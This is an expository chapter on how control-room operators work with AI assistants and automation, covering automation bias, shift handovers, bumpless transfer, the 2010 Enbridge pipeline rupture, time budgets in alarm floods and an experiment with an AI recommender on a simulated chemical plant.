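When the operator and the assistant work from the same facts, their errors are more likely to be correlated. If two forecasts are each typically off by 10 MW, their average is typically off by 7.1 MW when the errors are unrelated and 8.7 MW when the correlation is 0.5. When the errors are identical, the average is still off by 10 MW, and agreement between the forecasts provides no new evidence.

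Entering line B's outage is still worthwhile because it removes a 200 MW error, which matters far more than the loss of independence. But once the operator has entered it, the assistant's agreement that B is out only repeats the operator's own report. If the operator had misheard the crew and entered the wrong line, the assistant would have agreed with that too. The meters are better evidence because their readings don't depend on what anyone entered.

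Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system improves, provided that the system draws at random on the same pool of information. New sensors or changed working habits can alter the overlap. Connecting the operators' log to the assistant could also change it, so the control room would need to measure it again afterwards.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured how much the errors in people's forecasts overlap with those of GPT-5, a language model from 2025. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions from prediction markets and published statistics, but only 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Load forecasts have the same problem when a storm arrives early.

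The researchers tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example by telling it to argue against the obvious view. Some of the instructions helped, but only one of twelve combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. In their mathematical analysis, the sign of the correlation matters for users who don't know how accurate the AI is. If the AI's forecasts carry some information and its errors are negatively correlated with the user's, some way of combining the two forecasts is certain to help. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only when the AI is informative enough and the user inaccurate enough to compensate.

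### When the advice comes first

Advice can also change the operator's judgment. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't report it. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

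Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, studied what happens when a planning tool is working outside its competence. They tested 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground, on changes of route around bad weather. There were three versions of the tool:

- In the sketching version, planners drew alternative routes themselves, and the computer estimated time and fuel.
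- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the route that used the least fuel.
- The automatic version had the same functions but displayed a suggested route from the start.

In the hardest case, the automatic tool suggested a route between two severe thunderstorm cells. The route was clear in the forecast, but such storms are volatile and the cells could merge. A tool that looks only for a route clear of forecast weather does not account for the chance that the forecast is wrong.

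*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The paper concludes that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if that person has already adopted the tool's assessment of the problem.

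In an easier case, pilots who sketched a route had to look closely at the point where it turned past a storm. They saw how near the route came to the storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of those who received a computed route looked at it on the national map and decided that it was fine. Having to ask for the computed route made little difference, since those pilots also explored fewer alternatives than the ones who sketched. Smith and colleagues regard "overreliance" as a shallow label for this behaviour, because the design had changed what the pilots looked at.

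The computer's suggestions also had benefits. In another case, nearly all the pilots with computed routes went north, while four of the ten who sketched chose a route to the south that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who sketched had never opened the wind map.

Byun and Wilder compared forecasts, not people's decisions before and after advice, so their data do not test this effect. How strongly current assistants sway control-room operators in this way is still unknown.

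### Keeping the judgments apart

One remedy is to have operators record their own forecast or preferred action before they see the assistant's. The advice then can't influence their first judgment, and engineers can use the paired forecasts to calculate the correlation between the operators' errors and the assistant's. But this takes time, and the pilots who missed the winds show that people working alone overlook good options. Operators can also still defer to the assistant afterwards, as many people did in the Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. The method suits the evening security check better than an overload that develops in minutes, and a control room could use it on a sample of decisions.

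Another remedy is to keep one source of information out of the assistant's calculation. The operator could compare the calculated load on line A with the reading from a meter that the assistant doesn't use, or with a forecast from another supplier. Agreement is then stronger evidence that the calculation is right. But the assistant is less accurate without that source, and the operator has to make the comparison. A second forecast also costs money and may use the same weather data as the first. For measurements, it is usually better to let the software use the meter and show the mismatch, as in the display for the two lines.

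Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that help people see which information is new. The training would require records of what operators knew at the time, which few control rooms are likely to have in usable form. Byun and Wilder's results suggest that just instructing a general-purpose model to be different is unreliable. Source labels like those on the two-line display are easier to provide, and they help operators avoid mistaking their own report for independent confirmation.

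A second person is not a dependable check on automation bias, since having another crew member present did not reduce it in cockpit studies. Every remedy also takes effort, and Ferrario and colleagues warn that a gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if it requires constant monitoring or long deliberation. They want researchers to report the effort a gain requires along with its size.

### How air traffic controllers learn a tool's limits

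Experienced staff often know where a tool goes wrong without formally measuring it. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, are studying this in British air traffic control through ethnography, observing people at their ordinary work and talking with them. They visited two operations rooms and simulator training sessions, spoke with 12 controllers for about an hour each, and also spoke with instructors. They aim to inform the design of AI agents that could manage aircraft.

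The controllers' current tools predict when aircraft will come too close to each other. One controller said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the conflicts a tool showed were not real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought about 90% of a tool's output was right and had learned to be careful in situations where it had caused trouble before.

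Controllers know where a tool is dependable and how to work around it elsewhere, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it. Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns *trust contours*, by analogy with the lines on a map. The idea is close to what Lee and See mean by specificity.

Controllers pass much of this knowledge to one another. They work in *watches*, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and they observe one another and exchange tips. This spreads useful warnings quickly, but it could spread bad habits just as easily. Watches also differ in how they use the same equipment. A control room that wants to keep such knowledge could record each tip with the situation in which it applies, for example "check the outage list after a call from a field crew".

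The study shows how controllers judge their tools, but it does not measure how often they are right to ignore an alert. It is small and still under way. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, provided controllers can recognise when to be careful. They add that the tools must behave transparently enough for controllers to learn this.

### Operators as handlers

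Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that familiarity matters more than transparency. He suggests that people who work with opaque AI systems should see themselves less as users than as handlers, like those of military dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but learns what is likely to make it misbehave. He argues mainly from military cases, in which decisions are urgent and mistakes can kill.

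Under this proposal, the future handlers take part while engineers are still training the system. They see which data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and they try to trick or break it. After it enters service, they help investigate failures and have a say in any retraining. Wood also makes them responsible for what the system does. He writes that explanations can help a handler who knows the system well, but that they may also create a false sense of security.

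For the two lines, the operators would try out the assistant in a simulator before the control room began to use it. They could take line B out of service without entering the outage, and watch the assistant put 200 MW on line A. That would teach them more about manual entries than a sentence in the written instructions. This trial is probably the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with dogs.

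Familiarity is a much less dependable guide during operation. An air traffic controller often finds out within minutes whether a predicted conflict was real, but a grid operator may follow wrong advice about line A for years without harm, as long as no other equipment fails at the wrong moment. Every uneventful shift then looks like evidence that the assistant works, and people tend to check automation less carefully when it has been reliable for a long time.

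A handler can see when a dog is nervous, but an operator may not sense that anything is wrong when an outage is missing from the system's data, because the resulting advice can look exactly like good advice. Wood acknowledges that AI systems fail for different reasons than animals do, including bad data and programming errors, and that nobody can be sure how they will behave in new surroundings. He also notes that a fault can spread across many networked systems. If several control rooms run the same software, their operators may all have learned to trust the same error.

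Operators can also become too attached to an assistant. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Control-room staff are unlikely to go that far, but they may defend a familiar assistant against evidence that it has become worse. Updates add to this problem because a new version or data connection can change where the assistant fails, while the operators' experience is with the old one. They should therefore repeat their attempts to break the assistant after every significant update, starting with the failures they think they know.

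## Handing over control and responsibility

Operators who know where an assistant fails still have to take over when it does. Control passes from operator to automation when someone switches a valve or a task to automatic, and returns when the automation stops or the operator steps in. Responsibility for the whole plant also passes from one crew to the next at every shift change. The person or system taking over needs the context that the previous one has built up. For simple controllers, engineers have an exact way to provide it.

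### Bumpless transfer

A proportional-integral controller, a very common device in process plants, sets a valve by this formula:

u = K e + I

Here u is the controller's output, or how far the valve opens. The error, e, is the gap between the target and the measured value, and K is a fixed multiplier. The integral term, I, adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while the measurement stays below the target.

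Suppose an operator has set the valve to 62% by hand, K is 2 and the error is 3%. The controller last ran some hours ago, and its integral term is still 40%. If the operator now switches to automatic, the output becomes 2 × 3 + 40 = 46%. The valve closes by 16 percentage points at once, although nothing in the plant has changed.

*Bumpless transfer* prevents this by resetting the integral term first:

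I = u_manual − K e = 62 − 2 × 3 = 56%

The first automatic output is then 6 + 56 = 62%, and the valve stays where it was. Because the error is still 3%, the integral term grows and the valve gradually opens.

Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that makes this calculation during manual operation, so the stored value is ready when the operator switches to automatic. If the controller has no integral term, it adjusts a fixed offset instead. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* gives a few lines of code that do the same for a controller that also responds to how fast the error changes.

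The method is exact because the controller's memory is a single number, engineers have a formula for what that number should be, and software can overwrite it. But nobody can directly read a person's understanding or list everything it should contain, and changing it requires telling or showing the person something and giving them time to absorb it.

When an operator hands a valve over to a controller, bumpless transfer carries over the valve's position but not the reason for it. The operator may have held the valve at 62% because a pump downstream was overheating. The controller has no input for the pump's temperature, so it will open the valve further to reach its setpoint. To hand over safely, the operator also has to cap the controller's output at 62% until the pump has cooled.

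### Giving a task to automation

Larger tasks need the same care. In the two-line case, with line B out for repair, the operator might let the assistant move some of the town's load to the neighbouring substation whenever line A approaches its limit. The assistant would need the goal, the limit, a list of the equipment it may switch, B's status and when the permission ends. If its model still showed B in service, it would do nothing while line A overloaded at the evening peak.

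As with an outage entry, the operator should first check the task in the form that the assistant will use. The operator and the assistant also need a shared rule for when the task goes back to the operator. This could happen when the measured load no longer matches the calculated load, or when the permitted switching will not be enough. In the second case, the assistant would need to warn the operator early enough to arrange something else.

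### Taking over from automation

When control passes from the software to the operator, the software can again keep the valve still during the handover. But an operator who has only been monitoring may not know how the plant got into its present state. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. People who supervise automation are often slower or less accurate when they take over than people who have been doing the job themselves, because they have had less reason to follow the details and less practice.

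A good controller can make this worse by hiding a fault. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and the controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve from 50% to 95% over several hours. The operator sees a flat line on the level display. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator takes over a plant with a large leak and no spare inflow. The controller's output had shown the leak for hours, because with almost no error, the output was nearly all integral term, which had grown to offset the leak. A trend line of valve position beside the level would have let the operator see this.

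The central irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's influential paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, although people cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour when little happens. Another is taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual from operators who have had little chance to practise. The most reliable automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

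Bainbridge also noted that some operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time. Designers can provide some of it by having the automation hold the plant steady, as the start-up program in the 2009 nuclear experiment did when it met a problem. This works only when action can be delayed, which is not the case with an overloaded line or a leaking pipe.

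A takeover message can save the operator some time. It should include what the automation has been doing, which limit it has reached, why it is stopping and which actions it has left unfinished. If a tank is leaking, "Inlet valve fully open, up from 50% since 09:00, level now falling" would point the operator towards a leak, while "Level control off" would leave them to work out everything else.

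### Does more automation make failures worse?

Takeovers might become harder as the *degree of automation* increases. Researchers measure this degree by which stages of a task the software performs (gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and acting on it) and how much of each it does. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the question. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the findings. With a higher degree of automation, people did better in routine work and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

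In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half the students, software detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, and students with the simpler version resolved the missed ones faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after their workload or fatigue had risen above its usual level. But the software failed about once every fifteen minutes, far more often than any control room would accept, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real control rooms.

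Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

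Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The procedure system itself kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties did follow the predicted trend, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
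- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in handling failures.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that evidence for the effect in complex work is still lacking. Their 2018 slides give statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. The overall test of situation awareness barely reached significance (p = 0.05), while the evidence for the operators' reported difficulties was stronger. In an earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe there, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on failures, but the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone.

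The dispute also concerns whether "degree of automation" is a useful idea at all. David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop the idea, defended it in 2018. He accepted that results were inconsistent but wanted more detailed models, and he argued against discarding the concept before there was a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that professionals did their own kind of work in just two of those. The experiment with air traffic controllers found no effect on any measure, and the one with airline pilots found only a benefit in routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the predictions may hold for simple tasks.

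They also pointed out that several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of automation for their pilots and given up, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many different ways. Similarly, when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to classify six nuclear scenarios by technical criteria, they found that they could justify almost any ranking.

The first of the five objections matters most for anyone designing an assistant. The nuclear study is some evidence that automating a procedure does not make crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. It offers little reassurance about an assistant that is itself wrong, for example because it has no information about line B's outage. The student experiments also do not justify choosing less automation for a control room on the assumption that it will be safer.

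### The Enbridge pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Its operators did not find out for more than 17 hours, and in that time they restarted it twice. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

Enbridge, a Canadian company, ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The line carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, compared the flows it expected from a model of the pipeline with the flows that meters recorded. A large enough gap set off an alarm, and a specialist analyst then had to interpret it. (All times below are eastern daylight time.)

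At 17:55 the Shift A operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown. At 17:58 the pipe tore open just downstream of the Marshall pumping station. The station shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost simultaneously, two for abnormal pressure and one for the station's shutdown. Within the same few seconds, the operator stopped the station as part of the plan, so the alarms seemed to result from his own action. By 18:03 he had also received the leak-detection system's most serious alarm.

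The analyst on duty attributed this to *column separation*, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe and breaks up the column of oil. Column separation also makes the software unreliable. The alarm cleared within minutes, because the software detects imbalances in flow and the flow had stopped. Nobody on the shift discussed it again, and the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

Column separation was a plausible explanation, since staff saw many such alarms when lines started or stopped. But it usually occurs at high points, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. In the previous year, the control centre had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none near Marshall. Staff could have checked the pipeline's elevation and the alarm history, but the operators accepted the explanation without doing so.

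Shift B took over between 20:00 and 20:30. Enbridge required outgoing staff to pass on specific information, but only by word of mouth. One of the two incoming shift leads later said that nobody had told him about the shutdown, the planned restart or the leak alarm. The incoming operator said he had heard about the restart and about an inspection tool in the pipe, which was why the Niles pumping station was closed. He had not heard about the alarms. He expected a difficult start because Niles was closed, so he already had an explanation for low pressure.

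At 21:25 a resident of Marshall phoned the emergency services about a very strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched for a gas leak, found none and left. Over the next 14 hours seven more people reported the smell, but the dispatchers told them the fire department had already investigated, and nobody called Enbridge.

The operator restarted Line 6B at 04:04, and the first leak alarm came eight minutes later. The analyst on this shift also blamed column separation. He then realised that the software did not have the correct settings for the closed valves at Niles, which made its alarms even less credible. After ten minutes there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall.

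Enbridge required staff to shut down a pipeline if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The company had adopted the limit after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, where staff had also mistaken a rupture for column separation. This time a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 05:00 he was pumping in 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping started. He shut the line down at 05:03.

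At 06:35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The analyst described the alarm as false, and the supervisor approved another attempt. The Sarnia operator later told investigators that he had warned of a leak and that the analyst had dismissed his concern. The second start, at 07:20, produced more alarms and hardly any pressure. The operator, whose shift was about to end, stopped it at 07:52 and told Sarnia, "Something about this feels wrong."

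The incoming Shift C leads heard that the line had column separation. Their operator questioned the missing oil during the handover. He then looked through the pressure records, saw that pressure at Marshall had dropped suddenly during the first shutdown, and told his shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," and he had no objection to a third start.

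At 11:17 a worker from a local gas company phoned to report oil in a creek. Within a minute or so, the control centre closed the valves on both sides of the rupture. About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

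### What each shift and the software knew

| Who | What they had | What they lacked or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-detection software | Flow imbalances large enough for its most serious alarm | The closed valves at Niles, until the analyst corrected the settings at about 05:00 |
| Control system | Zero pressure at Marshall, pressure records, alarm history and the pipeline's elevation | Staff had to look these up and compare them |
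| Shift A | Pressure alarms, an automatic station shutdown and a leak alarm, all within about five minutes | The next operator said he had not heard about the alarms |
| Shift B | Repeated leak alarms, almost no pressure and a large gap between oil pumped and oil received | The pressure drop at 17:58 |
| Shift C | The column-separation explanation, the missing volume and, after a search, the pressure drop | Anyone at the site to check |
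| People in Marshall | A strong smell from the first evening | The fact that an oil pipeline nearby had lost pressure |

Shift B passed on an explanation, column separation, which was harder to question than the readings behind it would have been. Nobody had confirmed it, but by the third shift two analysts, two shift leads and a supervisor supported it. They had not reached it independently, so their agreement added little evidence that it was correct.

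Responsibility also became unclear. Operators had the authority to stop the flow and were supposed to use the analysts' advice. Analysts were instructed to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and to leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. In practice, staff asked whether an alarm was "valid" or "false" and treated the answer as the decision. The analyst on shift B later told investigators that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had effectively become the team's leader because the supervisor deferred to him.

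A better handover might not have been enough. Shift B had plenty of its own evidence and broke the ten-minute limit anyway. Shift C found the crucial pressure drop and still got permission to restart. The NTSB blamed inadequate training for the long delay and did not single out the shift changes. Even so, a warning that made shift B investigate before the first restart could have prevented about four-fifths of the spill.

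### A handover procedure

A shift handover needs five kinds of information and a check that the next person has understood it. The table shows what the operator on shift A could have passed on at 20:00, using only facts available at the time and limits already in Enbridge's procedures.

| Part | What to pass on | For Line 6B at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|
| State | What is running, what is out of service and which readings are unusual | Line shut down; zero pressure at Marshall; Niles closed |
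| Open problems | Anything without a confirmed cause, including alarms that have cleared | Pressure alarms at 17:58 and a serious leak alarm by 18:03; cause not confirmed |
| Actions under way | Work in progress and what comes next | Inspection tool in the pipe; restart due at about 04:00 |
| Assumptions | Explanations and predictions, with who made them and what supports them | The analyst suspects column separation; nobody has checked the elevation or visited the site |
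| What would change the plan | Specific readings or events, and what to do about them | If pressure does not recover within ten minutes of starting, or deliveries fall more than 10% short, shut down and treat it as a leak |
| Read-back | The incoming operator explains the situation and the plan in his or her own words | "Marshall is at zero, and we haven't ruled out a leak. I'll find out why before I start." |

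The fourth and fifth parts are the easiest to leave out, because the outgoing operator may no longer think of an explanation as an assumption. Writing down what would disprove the explanation gives the incoming crew a reason to stop that does not depend on anyone's confidence at four in the morning, when they have already worked to get the line going.

A read-back shows that the incoming operator understood the message, but it can't reveal a fact that the outgoing operator forgot. The incoming operator should therefore also look at the main trends for the previous shift and ask about anything odd, preferably before hearing the outgoing operator's explanation. Shift C's operator found the pressure drop this way. People who were not present for the first diagnosis have less reason to defend it, so a shift change is a good chance to catch a mistake.

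The procedure takes time, and the first operator of Line 6B was also responsible for three other pipelines. A full review of every line would probably soon become a formality. It makes more sense to describe routine equipment in a sentence and spend the time on equipment with an unexplained alarm, a temporary setting or a restart due on the next shift. If the plant is in trouble, the outgoing crew should stay until it is stable or until both crews agree who is doing what. The two operators also need to state exactly when responsibility passes, so that neither assumes the other is dealing with an alarm.

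### Letting an assistant draft the handover

An assistant can save the outgoing operator much of the writing at shift handover. It can collect equipment states, alarms, outages and manual entries from the shift's records, and a language model can turn them into a readable note. The operator then corrects the draft, adds what the records lack and remains responsible for the note.

Suppose the shift changes at 14:00 in the control room for the town's power supply. The assistant's draft handover note might read: "Line B out for repair, expected back at 16:00. Line A carrying 400 MW, limit 450 MW. Forecast for 18:00 is 470 MW." All of this matches the records. But at 13:40 the repair crew phoned to say they had found a second damaged part and might need until 19:00, and the operator has not logged the call. Nothing in the draft shows that this information is missing, so the next operator could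 reasonably conclude that the evening peak will be no problem.

Fixed headings make some omissions visible. If nobody has entered any assumptions, the note should show an empty field marked "not yet completed", which the operator has to fill in. The model should not enter "no assumptions" itself. Each statement needs its source and time, as on the two-line display, so "back at 16:00" would appear as the crew's estimate made at 10:20.

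Software can also compare the draft with the records. The draft should keep every serious alarm from the shift until someone records a confirmed cause. A draft that included only active alarms would have left out Line 6B's leak alarm, which had cleared two hours before the shift change. The note could also give the total, such as "31 alarms, 4 described below", with a link to the rest.

Summarising can change how certain a statement sounds. "The analyst suspects column separation" could easily become "column separation caused the alarm", and the next shift would receive a guess as a fact. The draft should name the person who made the judgement and quote the original log entry. The outgoing operator should write down the assumptions and the conditions for changing the plan before reading the draft, so that it does not influence what they write.

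Telephone calls need a different check, because their content may not be in any record. Many control rooms log the time and phone number of each call. If the log lists six calls with field crews and the operators' entries cover only five, the assistant can ask about the sixth before the operator goes home. At 13:55, a prompt such as "Is there anything to hand over from the line B crew's 13:40 call?" would probably recover the new finishing time.

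## Sharing context when there are only minutes to act

Entering an outage or asking about a telephone call takes a minute or two. That delay hardly matters at a shift change, but in an emergency it leaves less time to act. Alarms may arrive faster than anyone can read them, and an operator who stops to type a message isn't watching the plant. The assistant's data also get older while it calculates.

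### Alarm floods

An *alarm flood* is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, sets the threshold at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. The flood ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, rates fewer than 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset as manageable, although they may be difficult if several need a complicated response.

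An operator who does nothing else has a minute for each alarm if 10 arrive in 10 minutes, but only six seconds if 100 do. Software can sort 100 alarms almost instantly, but how well it sorts them depends on the context it has. For example, while a crew is repairing line B, a "no voltage" alarm from B is normal and needs no response. Software with no record of the repair might put that alarm at the top of the list.

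### A fifteen-minute budget

Suppose line B is still out at 18:00 and the town's demand reaches 470 MW, 20 MW more than line A can carry. After 15 minutes of overload, line A's protection will disconnect it, blacking out the town. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for three versions of the same evening.

| Step | Outage entered earlier | Outage not entered | Outage entered and plan prepared |
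|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the overload | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Telling the assistant about the repair | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Computing a remedy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading and checking it | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Telephoning and switching | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **16** | **8** |
| **Time left** | **2** | **1 too late** | **7** |

If the operator spends three minutes typing and confirming the entry now, that is enough to miss the limit. Those three minutes would not have mattered in the morning, straight after the crew's call.

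In the last column, the assistant worked out during the afternoon what to do if the repair ran late, so it only has to recheck the plan against current readings. The operator has already read the plan and looks only for what has changed. The neighbouring control room has already agreed to take some of the load, so the call is a short confirmation. Detection and switching still have to wait for the overload. Operators never use most backup plans, so the preparation may take more time than it saves, but it happens during a quiet afternoon.

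A plan that usually takes 13 minutes will sometimes take longer. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, a study of procedure support for nuclear control rooms, follow US regulatory guidance that describes the time operators need with a lognormal distribution. This has a long tail on the slow side, because people can be much slower than usual but not much faster. If m is the median time and L the limit, the chance of being late is

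1 − Φ(ln(L/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.28 is the spread that the guidance recommends. With the three totals as medians and a limit of 15 minutes, the chance of missing the limit is about 30% with the outage entered, 59% without it and 1% with a prepared plan. The guidance is for actions inside the control room, so these figures are only rough. Still, two spare minutes out of fifteen are a much thinner margin than they look.

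A plan that arrives in time can still fail if its data are out of date. Suppose the assistant takes its readings at minute 1, when line A carries 470 MW against a limit of 450 MW and its load is rising by 2 MW a minute. Moving 40 MW to the neighbouring substation immediately would bring the line down to 430 MW. But if the operator finishes switching at minute 13, the load will have risen to 494 MW, and the move will leave 454 MW on the line, which is still over the limit. With the prepared plan, switching ends at minute 8 and the same move leaves 444 MW. The assistant should therefore base its calculation on the time when switching will be complete, and show the operator what time it has assumed.

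### Predicting how long an action takes

Timing operators in a simulator is the best way to set such a time budget, but designers may want an estimate before they have built the screen. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, predict how long one action takes on a digital nuclear control panel. Their model adds up the time for finding the right item, telling it apart from similar ones, moving the mouse and operating the control. Its inputs are the number of items on the screen, the number with similar names and the distance the cursor has to travel. They fitted the model separately to students and to experienced operators.

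On data not used to fit the model, the average error was 3.17 seconds and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.664, so the predictions account for a little under half of the variation. That may be enough to choose between two layouts of an outage form. Errors can add up over a long sequence, though, and one screen sequence in *NuHF-Claw* needs 11 interactions in a row. The model also leaves out failed attempts and does not cover diagnosis or telephone calls, which take most of the fifteen minutes.

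### Experiments on a simulated chemical plant

Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, an EU-funded research project, tested people with an AI recommender during alarm floods. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. Most of the 92 volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and the others included doctoral candidates and professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones that the researchers added on purpose.

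The researchers divided the volunteers into four equal groups:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everybody went through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic control of the nitrogen that keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank fails. The participant has to set the flow by hand.
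2. The nitrogen supply itself fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow down a pump in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly.
3. A temperature control fails, and so does its manual substitute. The participant has to call the supervisor, who sends out a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms go off.

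The order was always the same, so tiredness may explain part of what happened in the third scenario.

### How the recommender works

The recommender combines two methods, which Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. The first is an *influence diagram*, a network of probabilities that links possible actions to physical quantities such as tank pressure, and these to consequences such as an implosion. Each consequence has a cost. The program looks ahead ten minutes, one minute at a time, and recommends the action a with the highest expected utility:

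EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) P(h | e)

Here h stands for each possible outcome, e for the current readings and U for the value of an outcome, which is negative for a loss.

The diagram also detects faults by flagging readings that rarely occur together. Suppose the nitrogen control is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time, so if they coincide only 1% of the time, a low flow on automatic suggests a fault. The program then tries possible faults until one explains the combination. In the second scenario, it first diagnoses a fault in the control valve. When the flow is still wrong ten seconds later, it diagnoses a fault in the nitrogen supply and recommends the backup.

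The second method, *reinforcement learning*, trains a program by trial and error to choose exact settings. In the first scenario, the diagram recommends a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the trained program narrows this to 5.6. If the program's value falls outside the diagram's range, the participant receives only the range.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, later added a *hidden Markov model*, which infers a hidden condition from a sequence of observable events. They gave it the plant readings, alarms and participants' clicks from the experiment. One of its three hidden conditions matched the people who went on to fail, with an accuracy of 95.8% in the third scenario. The assistant could use this as a warning to step in, but the team has not yet tried it during a live emergency.

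### What happened with and without suggestions

The main comparison is between groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the AI suggestions. (The papers give slightly different numbers of participants, about 23 to 25 in each group.)

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people who received suggestions reacted and corrected the fault significantly faster than those who didn't in the first two scenarios, but not in the third. Part of the gain may come from early warning, since the recommender could identify a fault before the first alarm. The researchers' rating of overall performance also depends mainly on speed. Abbas and colleagues compared the final consequences for the plant and found them nearly the same in both groups.

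People with suggestions reported less frustration on a standard six-question workload questionnaire, but the other five questions and the overall score showed no significant difference. Their heart rates tended to be lower, though the evidence was borderline. The papers' conclusion that the recommender reduced workload is therefore stronger than the data support.

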